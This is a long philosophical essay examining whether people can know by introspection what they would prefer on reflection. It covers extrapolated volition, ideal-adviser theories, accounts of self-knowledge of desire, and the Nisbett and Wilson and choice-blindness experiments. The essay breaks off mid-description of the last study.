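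Shemmer raises a problem about how the informed self decides what to advise. Suppose it has developed a fine palate and wants expensive wine, but knows that the actual self would not enjoy the wine enough to justify the price. It then needs a standard for adjusting its wishes before passing them on. If it consults only its own interests, its advice may be worth no more than the opinion of a man who would like his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. If it has to be benevolent, the definition is circular, because benevolence means aiming at the well-being that the theory is meant to define. Zhuang (2025) presses a similar dilemma, arguing that Railton's analysis either fails to explain why the informed desires should have force for the actual person or is circular.

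The circularity is a bigger problem for a theory of well-being than for premise 1, since a preference need not aim at anyone's good. A person might prefer to spend their savings on a stranger's operation, and would still prefer it with full information. But Shemmer's question about standards still applies. If extrapolation changes someone's tastes, a ranking based on the new tastes may be as foreign to them as the wine.

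### Distance, spread and muddle

Yudkowsky allows that extrapolation may not give a clear answer. His measures of distance, spread and muddle describe how it can fall short, though he calls them ad hoc and expects to replace them with something more elegant.

*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now, and it also depends on how firm the steps leading to the result are. Fred's wish for the other box is at a short distance, since he would agree as soon as he heard where the diamond was. His rejection of the plan to kill Steve is at a medium distance, because he would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, the present person would find the result incomprehensible, rather than annoying or shocking. Yudkowsky imagines future selves who have an 80 per cent chance of placing enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons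 that nobody alive could follow. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. A distant self's warnings therefore deserve more trust than its positive instructions.

*Spread*, or unpredictability, can have several sources. A person might have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on quantum chance, on facts that nobody knows or on a calculation too long for anyone to carry out. Yudkowsky treats these sources alike because they all prevent prediction, but premise 1 requires distinguishing chance from the other two. When the answer depends on an unknown fact or a long calculation, there is already something the person would prefer, and the only difficulty is finding it, but there may be no such preference yet when the answer depends on chance.

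A person's wish to improve can reduce or increase the uncertainty about what they would prefer on reflection. Someone may be undecided between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City, although a nicer version of them would predictably move to Australia. Extrapolating to that nicer version removes the uncertainty. But if someone cannot decide what kind of person to become, the uncertainty grows, because that one decision may affect millions of later choices.

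*Muddle* is inconsistency. For example, a person might not want a banana if given one, but complain indignantly if not given one. No amount of information about bananas would resolve this inconsistency. Yudkowsky also describes a muddled Fred, who refuses to consider that his box might be empty or to discuss what should happen if it is, but would be bewildered and indignant to find it empty.

### Whether one mind could compare many lives

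Full-information theories are most demanding when a person is choosing between whole lives. In *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) describes the attraction of a "birds-eye point of view", from which a person could see all their possible lives, and see each as they would if they were living it. Rosati and Sobel separately argued in the mid-1990s that no one could occupy this point of view.

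Sobel's argument starts from the claim that a person can judge some lives only by experiencing them. In *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of Sobel's 1994 article, the LessWrong contributor gwern divides the argument by how the adviser gets the experience. An adviser who lives the lives one after another will remember the earlier ones during the later ones. Sobel's example is a first kiss, which an adviser who has already lived through several cannot experience as someone who has never kissed anyone would.

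Suppose instead that the adviser forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. Remembering a life from a changed point of view may be very unlike living it, so the adviser may no longer be able to judge it fairly. The adviser's opinions may also differ over time, and someone would then have to decide which opinion counts. Sobel also suggested that the process might drive the adviser mad, or leave them so used to a superior life that they thought the actual person better off dead.

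Rosati argues that to appreciate some lives fully, a person must already have a certain character. Choosing liquorice ice cream over peach leaves a person's tastes much as they were, but someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness is choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. As Norlin summarises the point, an adviser who could appreciate both lives would be such a chameleon that they would have no personality of their own with which to prefer one. In *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's related claim that the limits idealisation removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

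Loeb's reasons are more practical. Learning enough to compare one's possible lives would take lifetimes, and the conclusion could change as new information came in. Counting only what the science of the person's day has established, as Brandt did, would stop the changes, but it would also make what is good for someone depend implausibly on when they live.

Several writers defend the idea of such an adviser. Norlin points out that Rosati shows only that imagining one leads to difficult puzzles, not that one is impossible. Gwern thinks that Sobel and Loeb wrongly give the adviser human weaknesses, since physics doesn't rule out a mind that could keep many lives in mind without going mad. Beaulieu argues that a good enough memory would let the adviser appreciate conflicting viewpoints. Anton Tupa, in a doctoral thesis that gwern describes, denies that judging a life requires taking on its viewpoint.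 These replies work best against the worry that the adviser would go mad. They are less convincing against Rosati, because her objection concerns what the adviser would prefer, however much the adviser can remember.

A simpler reply is to require less information. Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments apply to accounts that require a person to know everything about their options, and that Rosati might accept an account that required only what the person is capable of knowing. Murphy also suggests that a more modest information condition might avoid the objections. Premise 1 requires only that the person know more, and Fred needs to know only one more fact. But a modest condition has to specify how much more the person learns. A buyer may hear that a house is cheap, then that the river nearby floods, and then that the town has built a wall against floods. If her ranking of the house and a flat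 reverses at each step, what she would prefer if she knew more depends on how much more she knows.

Readers of gwern's outline argued about how much the objections prove. One compared Alice, who spends her only day of life reading a good book, with Bob, who spends his being beaten up by angry baboons. Since anyone can see that Alice's life is better, the reader concluded that people can judge lives. Another replied with two computer programs, one that halts at once and one that halts only if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, an unproved claim about even numbers and primes. Knowing that the first program halts does not refute Alan Turing's proof that no general method can determine whether each possible program halts. Both readers have a point, because people can judge easy cases like Alice and Bob even if some harder comparisons have no answer.

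Another reader thought that a theory of well-being should leave some pairs of lives unranked, just as a good definition of baldness should not draw a sharp line between two heads that differ by a few hairs. If a person's informed selves would disagree about which of two lives to recommend, the lives are incomparable for that person. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, is similarly cautious about moral judgments, holding that nobody can know in advance how determinate they will turn out to be. The reader's suggestion fits premise 1 well, because a person can have a definite extrapolated preference about baboons without having one about every possible career.

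### Reflection that ends in different places

A person could reflect on the same facts in two different ways, make no logical error in either, and end up with different preferences. For example, a doctor wondering whether to give up medicine for music might read a contented cellist's memoir and then a report on how little most musicians earn. If she had read the report first, she might have seen the cellist as a lucky exception. Her mood may matter too, if the cellist's life appeals to her more at the end of a bad week.

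A natural reply is that order and mood are interference. Sobel's ice cream testers vary the order of the flavours for this reason, and the doctor could put the question aside and return to it when she is rested. If her answers then agreed, the earlier difference would count as interference. But this method depends on her coming to each trial in much the same state, and the effect of an argument can't always be removed between trials, as a flavour can be by rinsing the mouth. A person who has accepted an argument may interpret everything she considers afterwards in terms of it.

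Shemmer describes an informed self who goes through a religious conversion that the available information permits but does not require. The convert wants the actual person to follow, but the actual person would find this unreasonable, even after hearing what the convert wants. Neither is mistaken about the facts, so more information may not bring them to agree. Railton's instrumental conception of reason does not settle the disagreement either, because on his view reason concerns how well actions serve a person's ends and cannot determine the ultimate ends themselves.

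One could let the person choose how to reflect. Yudkowsky includes this in his definition, since he wants volition "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", and he would first ask whether Fred wants a desire counted, then ask what Fred's volition is. This rules out some bad procedures, since almost nobody wants a blow to the head or a week without sleep to decide their values.

But the choice of procedure raises the original problem again. If Fred's present wishes determine how he should reflect, the result depends on wishes that may be uninformed or conflicting. If his improved wishes determine it, someone has to improve him before knowing which improvement he would approve, which is circular. It is also not enough for the person who comes out of a procedure to approve of it, because a boy might be grateful for his education whether he grew up in a monastery or in a family of sceptics.

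Full information may not be a neutral starting point that avoids the circle. Someone who knew every fact could not put off a decision in the hope of learning something new, but a human mind would have to change enormously to hold so much, and there may be many ways to change it. Full information also doesn't settle which of two conflicting wishes should take priority when neither rests on a mistake.

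The underlying difficulty may be that human minds don't store values separately from everything else. A satellite navigation system stores its destination apart from its map, so an engineer can replace an outdated map, keep the destination and work out exactly which route the system would then choose. If people worked this way, extrapolation would be straightforward, because one could correct their beliefs and keep their aims. But the doctor's beliefs, feelings and habits are mixed together. She may love medicine partly because it helps people, partly because her father admired doctors and partly because she has done it for 20 years. If reflection weakened the effect of her father's admiration, there might be no fact about whether it had removed an error or replaced one of her values.

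Some of the doctor's preferences may still be settled. Some strings of English words are plainly ungrammatical and others are doubtful, even though the grammar is not written down in any one place in speakers' heads. Scattered facts about how people speak settle the clear cases. Scattered facts about the doctor could likewise settle that she would never prefer a career of defrauding her patients, while leaving open whether she would prefer medicine or music.

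### Letting several selves vote

If different courses of reflection lead to different selves, one response is to consult many of those selves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested handling uncertainty between moral theories by imagining a parliament in which the theories have delegates. For a single person, the delegates would be versions of that person who had started reflecting at different ages and developed along different paths. They would vote on choices and could give way on matters they cared less about in exchange for support on others.

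A parliament of informed selves avoids some of Sobel's objections. No member has to live several lives or forget one before starting the next, and disagreements between members are left for the parliament to resolve. But since no member has lived every life, each may misjudge the lives that the others know. Members used to a far better existence might still think the actual person better off dead. Someone also has to decide who gets a seat, and if most courses of reflection lead to madness, most members chosen at random would be mad.

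Voting does not always produce a consistent ranking, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century. Suppose a man is choosing between a city, a village and the coast, and three of his extrapolated selves rank them as follows.

- Self 1: city, village, coast
- Self 2: village, coast, city
- Self 3: coast, city, village

Two of the three selves prefer the city to the village, two prefer the village to the coast, and two prefer the coast to the city. Each self is consistent, but the majority's preferences are circular. Trading could break the circle if one self cared much more than the others, though the result would depend on how the strength of their feelings was compared.

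How serious these faults are depends on what the parliament is for. It could be a useful way to estimate what is good for someone, even if it sometimes errs. Premise 1 is a stronger claim, about what a preference is. If a parliament's verdict *is* the man's preference, a change in the voting rules could change what he prefers, and he could fairly ask why those rules have authority over him.

### Signal and noise

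LessWrong contributors reached a similar impasse when they argued about whether people can be wrong about their preferences. One side held that the answer a person gives about their preferences differs from the correct one, so it is at best a noisy signal. The other side replied that whims are all anyone ever observes. Anyone who dismisses some whims as noise therefore needs to explain how to tell the noise from the signal.

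The demand for a criterion is easy to meet when one of a person's wishes depends on a belief or a calculation that serves another wish. A woman who wants as much money as possible might take £120 over a pair of payments worth £90 and £35, because she has added the pair up as £115. Her choice is noise, since her own aim and correct arithmetic favour the pair, and she would agree on seeing the sum. Fred's choice of box is similar. But when the same woman picks a red scarf over a blue one on a whim, she may have no further aim that would make the choice wrong. The demand is also much harder to meet when two basic wishes conflict, as the doctor's may.

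A true preference, like an unstated utility function, could exist even if nobody could produce it, so the demand to produce one also has limits. But someone who says that a whim departs from a person's true preference should be able to say what fact about the person makes the other preference the true one, even if nobody can yet detect that fact.

In November 2025, a commenter gave another reason to distrust present answers, arguing that a person's present judgments are not their real preference because the process that will settle the preference has not yet run. That process might reveal a preference already fixed by facts about the person and the world, just as calculating the thousandth decimal digit of the square root of two reveals a digit that was already fixed. Or it might create the preference, as an election determines who will be mayor. Before the vote, people have opinions and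 forecasts, but there is not yet a winner to discover. If reflection is like the election, the commenter is right that present judgments are not the final preference, but those judgments are not mistaken about it either, since it does not exist yet.

### What introspection could know

How much introspection could reveal about what a person would prefer on reflection depends on how determinate that preference is. A way of reflecting is acceptable if the person would let it decide the matter. A preference for one outcome over another is determinate if every acceptable way of reflecting leads to it, and partly determinate if most do or if it holds for only some pairs of outcomes. There is no determinate preference to find if the acceptable ways lead to different preferences with no pattern, or if nothing makes one way more acceptable than another. Which of these is true may vary from question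 to question for the same person.

When there is a definite answer to what a person would prefer on reflection, introspection can reveal some of the facts that determine it, such as Fred's wish for a diamond. In the example where Fred hates Steve, Fred can notice that he hopes to hate no one and, if he is honest with himself, may also notice that this hope conflicts with his plan. He still cannot work out by introspection what he would prefer on reflection, but the shorter the distance between that preference and his current one, the fewer facts and thoughts he is missing.

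Partial determinacy makes confidence risky in a different way. If two-thirds of the acceptable ways of reflecting would lead the doctor to music, her strong pull towards music may accurately reflect where she stands now, but she would be wrong to conclude that she has discovered a settled extrapolated preference. Her best answer might be that she leans towards music and that nothing yet settles the matter. She can't infer this from feeling torn, because people also feel torn when there is a definite answer and they lack a fact. Introspection could reveal some kinds of muddle, such as a circle in her rankings, but not which ranking she would give up to break the circle.

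If there is no determinate fact about what a person would prefer on reflection, premise 1 implies that they have no preference between the outcomes. Introspection would then fail to identify a preference only because they have none. But it would be odd to tell a woman who has weighed two careers and chosen music that she prefers neither. Her present preference and the desires she endorses would be better candidates for what she prefers, and she can learn about both by asking herself.

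## How people know what they want

According to Premise 2, introspection yields only present judgments and feelings. Whether that is right depends on what people do when they ask themselves what they want, which philosophers disagree about. Some think people detect their desires. Others think people consider the thing they might want, make up their minds about it, or interpret their own thoughts and feelings.

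In *Knowing What I Want*, Byrne describes Jim, an office worker who knows he wants a cup of tea without having to watch himself put the kettle on. Jim has *peculiar access* to this desire because he can learn of it in a way that his colleague Pam can't. He also has *privileged access* if his beliefs about his own desires are more likely to amount to knowledge than his beliefs about Pam's. A person can have either kind of access without the other. For example, someone may have peculiar access to their own anxiety and still judge it less accurately than their friends do. Byrne thinks people would rarely question Jim's claim to want tea, since Jim will drink it and look satisfied, but that it wouldn't be unusual to doubt whether Jim really wants to run the company or stay single for ever.

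Byrne deals only with desires and sets preferences aside. A person who knows they want both curry and sushi still has to find out which they want more, so an account of how people know their desires explains only part of how they know their preferences.

### Detecting a desire

John Locke wrote in 1689 that the mind perceives its own operations much as it perceives material things, and that this could fairly be called "internal Sense." In modern versions of the inner-sense account, such as David Armstrong's (1968) and Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich's (2003), a mechanism in the mind scans for mental states and produces beliefs about them. When Jim wants tea, the mechanism detects the desire and he comes to believe that he wants tea, without having to reason about it.

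This account explains well how people know about desires they see no reason to have. In *Deep, dark…or transparent?*, Ashwell (2012) describes wanting to watch another episode of a crime drama when she should be working. She knows she has this desire, but not because she has judged the programme worth watching. If a direct causal link between the desire and her belief that she has it explains how she knows, she asks, why not suppose that people know all their desires this way?

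Byrne objects that a separate scanner could break down on its own. A woman whose scanner had failed might still reason well and scratch her shin, but she would have to infer from the scratching that she probably had an itch. No such people seem to have been found. This is some evidence against a scanner, though a defender could reply that the scanner depends so heavily on the rest of the mind that it never fails alone.

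If the inner-sense account is right, premise 2 is true almost by definition. On that account, introspection works like a scanner that detects only the mental states a person already has. However accurate it was, it would miss the choice Fred would make with full knowledge.

### Looking at the thing wanted

Gareth Evans pointed out in 1982 that a person asked whether they think there will be a third world war attends to the same facts as a person asked whether there will be one. Philosophers call this way of knowing one's mind *transparency*, because the person looks through the belief to what it is about. Byrne states it as a rule: if something is so, believe that you believe it. Anyone who takes a claim to be true already believes it, so applying the rule gives them the right answer. The rule doesn't work for other people's beliefs, since a coin in Jim's pocket gives him no reason to think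 that Pam believes it is there. It therefore explains both peculiar and privileged access to beliefs without an inner scanner.

Extending the rule to desires is harder. Byrne first considers "if an option is the best one, believe that you want it", but this fails in two kinds of case. He may judge that the Indian restaurant across the street is the best choice and still know that he also wants to go to the sushi bar across town. Or he may dislike both cuisines and go to the Indian restaurant only because his tedious companion would otherwise refuse to publish his poetry. The restaurant is then his best option, but he does not want to go. Byrne therefore replaces "best" with "desirable", meaning pleasant, excellent or otherwise attractive, which includes the sushi bar and excludes the dinner with the tedious companion.

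The revised rule can also fail. A man lying miserably on his sofa may know that a bike ride by the river would be desirable but not want to go. Byrne replies that people mostly want what they judge desirable, so the rule usually gives a true answer. He also explains why the man does not wrongly conclude that he wants to cycle. The man realises that he intends to stay on the sofa, although he thinks staying there is neither desirable nor better than cycling. If he wanted to cycle, he would have no reason not to get up.

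Ashwell argues that this explanation covers too few cases. A person may know that they don't want to exercise even when the sofa is comfortable and they have good reason to stay on it. Ashwell herself judges that having children in a loving home would be valuable, but she has no desire to have them, and she also thinks well of the childless life she intends to lead. Byrne's explanation does not apply to her, because the option she intends to take is desirable too. She adds that someone who stays on the sofa for no good reason would have to know that they didn't want to exercise before they could form the intention to stay.

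This last point is not decisive, because people can end up staying put without first forming a view of what they want. The example of children is harder for Byrne. He can dismiss some of Ashwell's other examples, such as a salad that she judges healthy but does not want, because his rule requires an option to be desirable overall, not just in one respect. But a person can think a life with children would be desirable overall and still not want it.

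Ashwell suggests that defenders of transparency should appeal to how valuable things *appear* instead of how valuable people judge them to be. A person can believe their dentist that flossing is worthwhile without its seeming at all attractive, just as they can take someone's word that there is a tree behind a fence without seeing it. Another glass of wine can seem attractive to someone who judges that it would be a bad idea, much as two lines can look unequal to someone who has measured them and found them equal. The proposal fits ordinary experience well, but Ashwell admits that it has a drawback. Wanting a thing probably causes it to appear valuable, so the account needs a special link between desires and appearances, the kind of link that transparency was supposed to make unnecessary. The dispute continues, and Roche (2023), in *Introspection, transparency, and desire*, defends a transparency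 theory that starts from Byrne's later work.

Jordi Fernández proposed another version in 2007. On his account, a person finds out whether they want a drink by considering having one, and in particular whether they feel like it. Marcus objects in *Knowing what you Want* that whether someone feels like a drink is as much a question about their mind as whether they want one. He also doubts that bodily sensations are detailed enough to tell a person that they want apple juice rather than pear juice.

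Transparency gets a person closer to their extrapolated preference than a scanner would, because it makes them consider reasons. Byrne accepts for the sake of argument that an option is desirable if the person would want it in ideal conditions, free of misery, drunkenness and ignorance. The man on the sofa would then know that cycling is desirable because he knows it would be enjoyable and invigorating. He could infer that he would want to go if he were less listless, even though he feels no desire to go now.

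But Fred's judgment uses only what he already knows. He judges that box A is the desirable one, and this judgment is as mistaken as his wish. A judgment that something is good may also fail to predict what a person would prefer on reflection. Ashwell might think about children for years, remain convinced that having them is valuable, and still prefer not to have them.

### Making up one's mind

In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran gives a different reason for looking at the thing wanted. Someone who wonders whether they want something can ask whether it is worth wanting. Byrne thinks the person infers the desire from the answer, whereas Moran thinks they form the desire, or form it afresh, by answering, and know about it because they have just made up their mind. Lawlor observes in *Knowing What One Wants* (2009) that, on Moran's account, a person who doesn't know what they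 want has normally failed to decide, rather than overlooked a fact about themselves.

Moran accepts that people can also discover desires in other ways, as when a patient takes her therapist's word that she wants revenge. But if she sees no reason for revenge, Moran considers her estranged from this desire, since she knows about it only as she might know about someone else's. Charles Taylor similarly held that people help shape their emotions, and the desires that go with them, by putting them into words. A woman who comes to see her discomfort as shame may find that she wants her pride back. Taylor added that people can't change their feelings simply by renaming them, because the new description has to feel right.

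Ashwell's wish to watch television does not fit Moran's account. She sees no good reason for it, but it still feels like her own, which is why she feels guilty about it. When her alarm rings, she may also decide that she ought to get up and know that she doesn't want to. Lawlor concludes that what a person wants and what they should want are separate questions. A man may find that he wants to leave his job and then decide that he shouldn't.

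Webber (2016) argues that Moran's model can cover desires only if people already have some other way of knowing them. This is plausible, because a person deciding whether a day at the beach is worth wanting will usually consider how much they feel like going. If so, making up one's mind can change or confirm a desire, but it can't be the only way to know what one wants.

Moran's account challenges premise 2 most directly, because it implies that asking oneself what one wants can create the answer. On this account, the person who has never compared two holidays, and finds a clear preference as soon as they do, decides between them rather than discovering a ranking they already had. They have also done a little of the thinking that extrapolation requires, and if they already know the relevant facts, a minute's thought may be enough.

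The result is still a present preference, formed with the information they have. If one of the hotels has closed its pool for repairs and they don't know this, they won't find out by making up their mind. People can't decide what they would prefer after learning more in the way they can decide what they prefer now, though their decisions may influence it. Someone who commits to a career in nursing at 25 will acquire friendships, skills and tastes that affect what they would want on reflection at 50.

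### Interpreting thoughts and feelings

Lawlor thinks that people often discover what they want by inference. In one example, Katherine is watching her young son sleep when the words "have another" come into her head. She is startled, and can't tell whether the words are an instruction, a question or the answer to something she has been considering. She begins to pay attention to related thoughts and feelings. As she puts away clothes her son has outgrown, she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn. When an acquaintance says she is pregnant, Katherine feels something that may be envy.

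Katherine tries out an explanation, "I think I want another", and notices how she reacts. She may feel settled, or she may think that this isn't quite it. She may then deliberately return to the scenes she has been imagining and notice that the child in them is always just like her son. Her new explanation is that she wants to relive her son's early years rather than have a second child.

In Lawlor's view, Katherine is looking for the causes of her thoughts and feelings. A desire is a good explanation if it makes sense of what she keeps imagining and if accepting it changes what she imagines next. For example, her envy may give way to hope, or she may stop asking whether to have a child and start asking how. Lawlor speculates that desires produce such images because many needs and feelings compete for a person's limited attention, and a desire that causes a vivid image with a coherent story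 is more likely to affect what the person does.

Katherine could feel settled and still be wrong. Lawlor notes that some people find uncertainty so uncomfortable that they cling to their first answer and try to live by it, while others never feel sure of any answer. Katherine might also keep the baby clothes for a few months to see how it feels to act as someone who wants another child. If she grew comfortable with the idea, she might have wanted another child all along, or she might simply have got used to it.

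Many philosophers deny that people need to infer their desires. Sydney Shoemaker argued that a rational person who wants something and understands what wanting is will say yes to "Shall I give you this?" and therefore also to "Do you want this?" Lawlor agrees that people who are thirsty or ill with flu seem to know at once that they want a drink or to feel better. But if someone could offer Katherine another child, she would not know what to say until she had examined the thoughts and feelings the offer provoked. The same may be true of a man who wonders whether he wants his mother-in-law to live with him.

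Katherine's case shows that premise 2 needs careful reading. She finds a series of images, feelings and words by introspection, but her conclusions go beyond them. She corrects her first answer without learning anything new about the outside world, and so probably comes closer to what she would prefer on reflection. But the desire she infers is one that affects her now. To work out whether she would want a second child if she knew how one would change her life, she would need other kinds of evidence, such as what parents of two children say and how her own wishes have changed in the past. She could include this evidence in the same inference, but she would no longer be relying on introspection alone.

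### Pleasure in a prospect

Marcus begins with a hungry diner who looks at a menu to find out what they want, which is puzzling because a menu describes the food, not the diner. Marcus argues that reading it leads the diner to imagine eating each dish, and that the desire for a dish *is* the pleasure of imagining it, so the diner doesn't have to infer the desire from the pleasure. The account covers only desires tied to the prospect of pleasure, which include desires for a career, a partner or a place to live as well as for food. It does not cover a parent's desire to divide the bacon equally between the children because that is fair.

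Marcus rejects inference as an account of how people ordinarily know such desires. In his example, Issa is hungry but doesn't know what for. Her room-mate Rudy tells her that she wants ice cream, because she is always glad when she has it and always regrets eating anything else. Issa believes him and goes to the freezer. Marcus thinks she may now know that she wants ice cream, but that she is following Rudy's advice rather than acting on her desire. She would be acting on it if she had woken in the night craving ice cream. Lawlor can accept much of this, since she claims only that inference is one common route to self-knowledge. Marcus accepts that interpreting one's thoughts can help a person get back in touch with a desire.

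On Marcus's account, people are often wrong about what they want. A person may long for an affair with a film star, have the affair and be miserable, even though the star behaves exactly as imagined. Marcus thinks the best description is that the person thought they wanted the affair but didn't. People know what they want only if getting it brings the pleasure they anticipated, so even someone on the way to the bar can't be certain they want the whisky they are about to order.

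If Marcus is right, introspection cannot settle even what a person wants now, because that depends partly on a reaction they have not yet had. But, as in the sushi example, it is at least as natural to say that the person was wrong only about what they would enjoy. And even if the affair were as enjoyable as they had hoped, they might still prefer, on reflection, not to have deceived their spouse.

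Both Marcus's diner and Lawlor's Katherine rely on imagination, which people tend to trust too much. In *What is It Like to Have a Crappy Imagination*, Arpaly describes an academic whose friends warned him that he would get no research done in the first months after his child was born. He dismissed the warning because he could picture himself working while the baby slept. Arpaly thinks desires one doesn't have are among the hardest things to imagine, and she recalls an old joke in which someone is glad to hate spinach because otherwise they would eat it, and it's horrible.

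Someone who used to be ambitious can imagine being ambitious again. But what a person would prefer on reflection may depend on tastes they have never had. If they try to find out by imagining an outcome and noticing how they feel, they may mistakenly judge it by the tastes they have now.

### Authority and accuracy

A therapist writing on LessWrong has argued that nobody is too stupid or too irrational to know what they want. In the main example, Ash wants to stop for ice cream after dinner. Bryce calls the wish stupid because ice cream is unhealthy and the money could buy malaria nets. The therapist replies that a want is a feeling, like hunger, and that only beliefs and actions can be irrational. Bryce can fairly call Ash's plan irrational only after showing that he understands Ash's goals and knows something that makes the plan likely to fail. Ash doesn't have to justify the want itself,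 or even be able to explain it.

The argument combines a claim about authority with a claim about accuracy. The claim about authority is that nobody else may declare Ash's wants invalid. This is a good rule for friends and couples, whether or not Ash is right. Similarly, election officials may not alter a vote, even if the voter misread the ballot.

The accuracy claim is that people know what they want. This is plausible for a sudden craving outside an ice cream shop, but less so for Katherine, who has plenty of feelings and can't tell what they amount to. The therapist concedes that some people are too cut off from their feelings to know what they feel, that some of the things people say they want are only things they think they should want, and that false predictions can influence wants. After these concessions, the claim is only that a feeling is whatever it is, and someone who accepts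 premise 2 can agree with that.

One reader pointed out that Bryce might instead mean that Ash would stop wanting ice cream if Ash knew everything it does to the body. This is a claim about Ash's extrapolated preference, and it could be true even though Ash really does want ice cream now. The therapist agreed that this differs from calling the enjoyment of ice cream stupid, but warned that people who say such things often imply that anyone who hears the facts and still wants the ice cream must be irrational. If Bryce predicts that the facts would change Ash's mind, and Ash listens to them and still wants the ice cream, Bryce should become less confident that he knows what Ash would prefer.

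## How accurate reports of present preference are

People can report which option they prefer, how strongly, and why, and any of these reports can be wrong while the others are right. For example, a woman who has viewed two flats may say that she much prefers the one by the park, mainly because of the light. She may indeed prefer that flat, but mainly because the agent showed it to her last.

Fred's case doesn't show how often present and extrapolated preferences differ. There may also be a gap between what someone says they prefer and what they presently prefer. Most experiments on self-reports provide evidence about this second gap, and their results depend heavily on which kind of report the experimenters asked for.

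### Which outcome a person prefers

It is hard to show that someone is wrong about how they rank their options. If the woman says that she prefers the park flat and then signs the lease for it, her report matches her choice, and psychologists have no third measure to check them against. They can look for people whose words and behaviour conflict.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) collected examples from earlier research on attitude change. In one experiment, Philip Zimbardo and his colleagues gave people painful electric shocks during a learning task and then asked them to repeat it. Some people heard a good reason for repeating it, such as the importance of the research, and others heard hardly any. Those given little reason then learned faster and their skin reacted less to the shocks, as if the shocks hurt less, but they did not report significantly less pain.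 In another experiment, people afraid of snakes looked at pictures of snakes while listening to what they took to be their own heartbeat, which stayed steady. They later went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same sounds and thought them meaningless, but they did not report less fear of snakes.

In most of the studies that Nisbett and Wilson found, the experiment changed what people did or how their bodies reacted but made no significant difference to what they reported. This is weak evidence that people misreport their preferences, because the reports were about pain, fear and similar states. A rating scale may also be too coarse to register a small change that skin measurements detect, and a person can go closer to a snake without being less afraid of it.

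People can also misremember their past opinions. In an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell, people wrote essays against their own views, and those who believed they had freely chosen to do so moved towards the position they had defended. They reported their new opinion, but when asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave the same answer. A comparison group remembered their old opinions accurately. Someone who says "I have always wanted this" may therefore want it now but be wrong about having always wanted it. This matters when people judge how far reflection might change their minds, because they may have forgotten how often they have changed them before.

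People can also give conflicting rankings when researchers ask the same question in two ways. *Cognitive Mechanisms of Subjective Value in Multi-Attribute Pricing*, a preprint, describes how people choose a smaller, sooner or safer reward over a larger, later or riskier one, yet put a higher price on the reward they turned down. A man might choose a near-certain £30 over a small chance of £200, but set a higher selling price for the gamble. Both answers may be accurate, because he may have one ranking when he chooses and another when he sets prices. If so, the question of which he "really" prefers has no answer without a reason to trust one method over the other.

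### The stocking study

Nisbett and Wilson were mainly interested in the reasons people give for their choices. Posing as consumer researchers, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it could have had an effect when asked directly. A similar study, in which 378 people compared four different nightgowns, also found a preference for items on the right.

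The researchers discovered this effect by accident, after failing to influence people's choices with smells. They guessed that shoppers look along a row from left to right and hold off on choosing the early items in case something better comes later.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly have caused it, using theories they mostly share with everyone around them, rather than by remembering how they made it. A fine weave is a plausible reason to like a pair of stockings, unlike the pair's place at the end of a table. If this is correct, an outsider who hears the situation described should give the same explanations as the person who chose.

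Nisbett tested this prediction with Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file about an applicant for a counselling job, in which the experimenters varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was, and then said how each detail had affected each judgment. Other women, who had not seen the file, guessed what the effects would be. The two groups gave very similar answers, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. On intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects, and the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. On likeability, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' reports did not predict the real effects, with correlations of −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11.

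Each of these figures compares averages for only five details, so none is decisive. Other psychologists later criticised the statistical tests, reanalysed the data and found evidence that the readers had some access to their own thinking.

The stocking study has weaknesses too, some of which Nisbett and Wilson pointed out themselves. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position because they did not want to look foolish. The study also shows only that position influenced the shoppers as a group. Some would have picked the same pair wherever it lay, so nobody can tell which denials were false. Nisbett and Wilson also deliberately picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong about their reasons, although their own predictions of what would have an effect turned out to be no better than their subjects'.

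Their conclusions were more limited than many later readers have supposed. They thought people are sometimes right about their reasons. Someone who dislikes a stranger for hitting them will say so and be right, because the blow is both memorable and a plausible cause. They also left open whether people could observe their own thinking if interrupted in the middle of a judgment or coached to attend to it, since they had tested neither. And they accepted that people know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than an observer does. This is odd given the shock and snake experiments, but it means that their main thesis largely doesn't challenge people's reports of what they prefer.

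A shopper who says "this pair is the best" can report her judgment correctly and be mistaken only about its cause. *The limits of introspection*, a LessWrong post, overlooks this when it cites Nisbett and Wilson as evidence that people make up their goals and preferences as they go along.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, defends the shopper further. It argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. On this view, the shopper did not fail to introspect anything, because the position of the stockings was never part of her thinking. This seems a fair defence of introspection, but it does not help her find out what she would prefer on reflection. For that, she would need to know that position influenced her choice, which introspection could not be expected to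 reveal. If she learned that the pairs were identical and that most people favour the right, she would presumably stop thinking that her pair was better.

### Explaining a choice they did not make

Nisbett and Wilson had to infer from a group's behaviour that people's explanations were false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to elicit a false explanation from an individual. They showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, they secretly swapped the photographs, then showed participants the face they had just rejected and asked why they had chosen it.

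According to NEJM Clinician, 120 participants each saw 15 pairs of faces and had two seconds, five seconds or as long as they liked to decide. The experimenters asked for reasons on six of the 15 trials and made the exchange on three of those. Some pairs were more alike than others.

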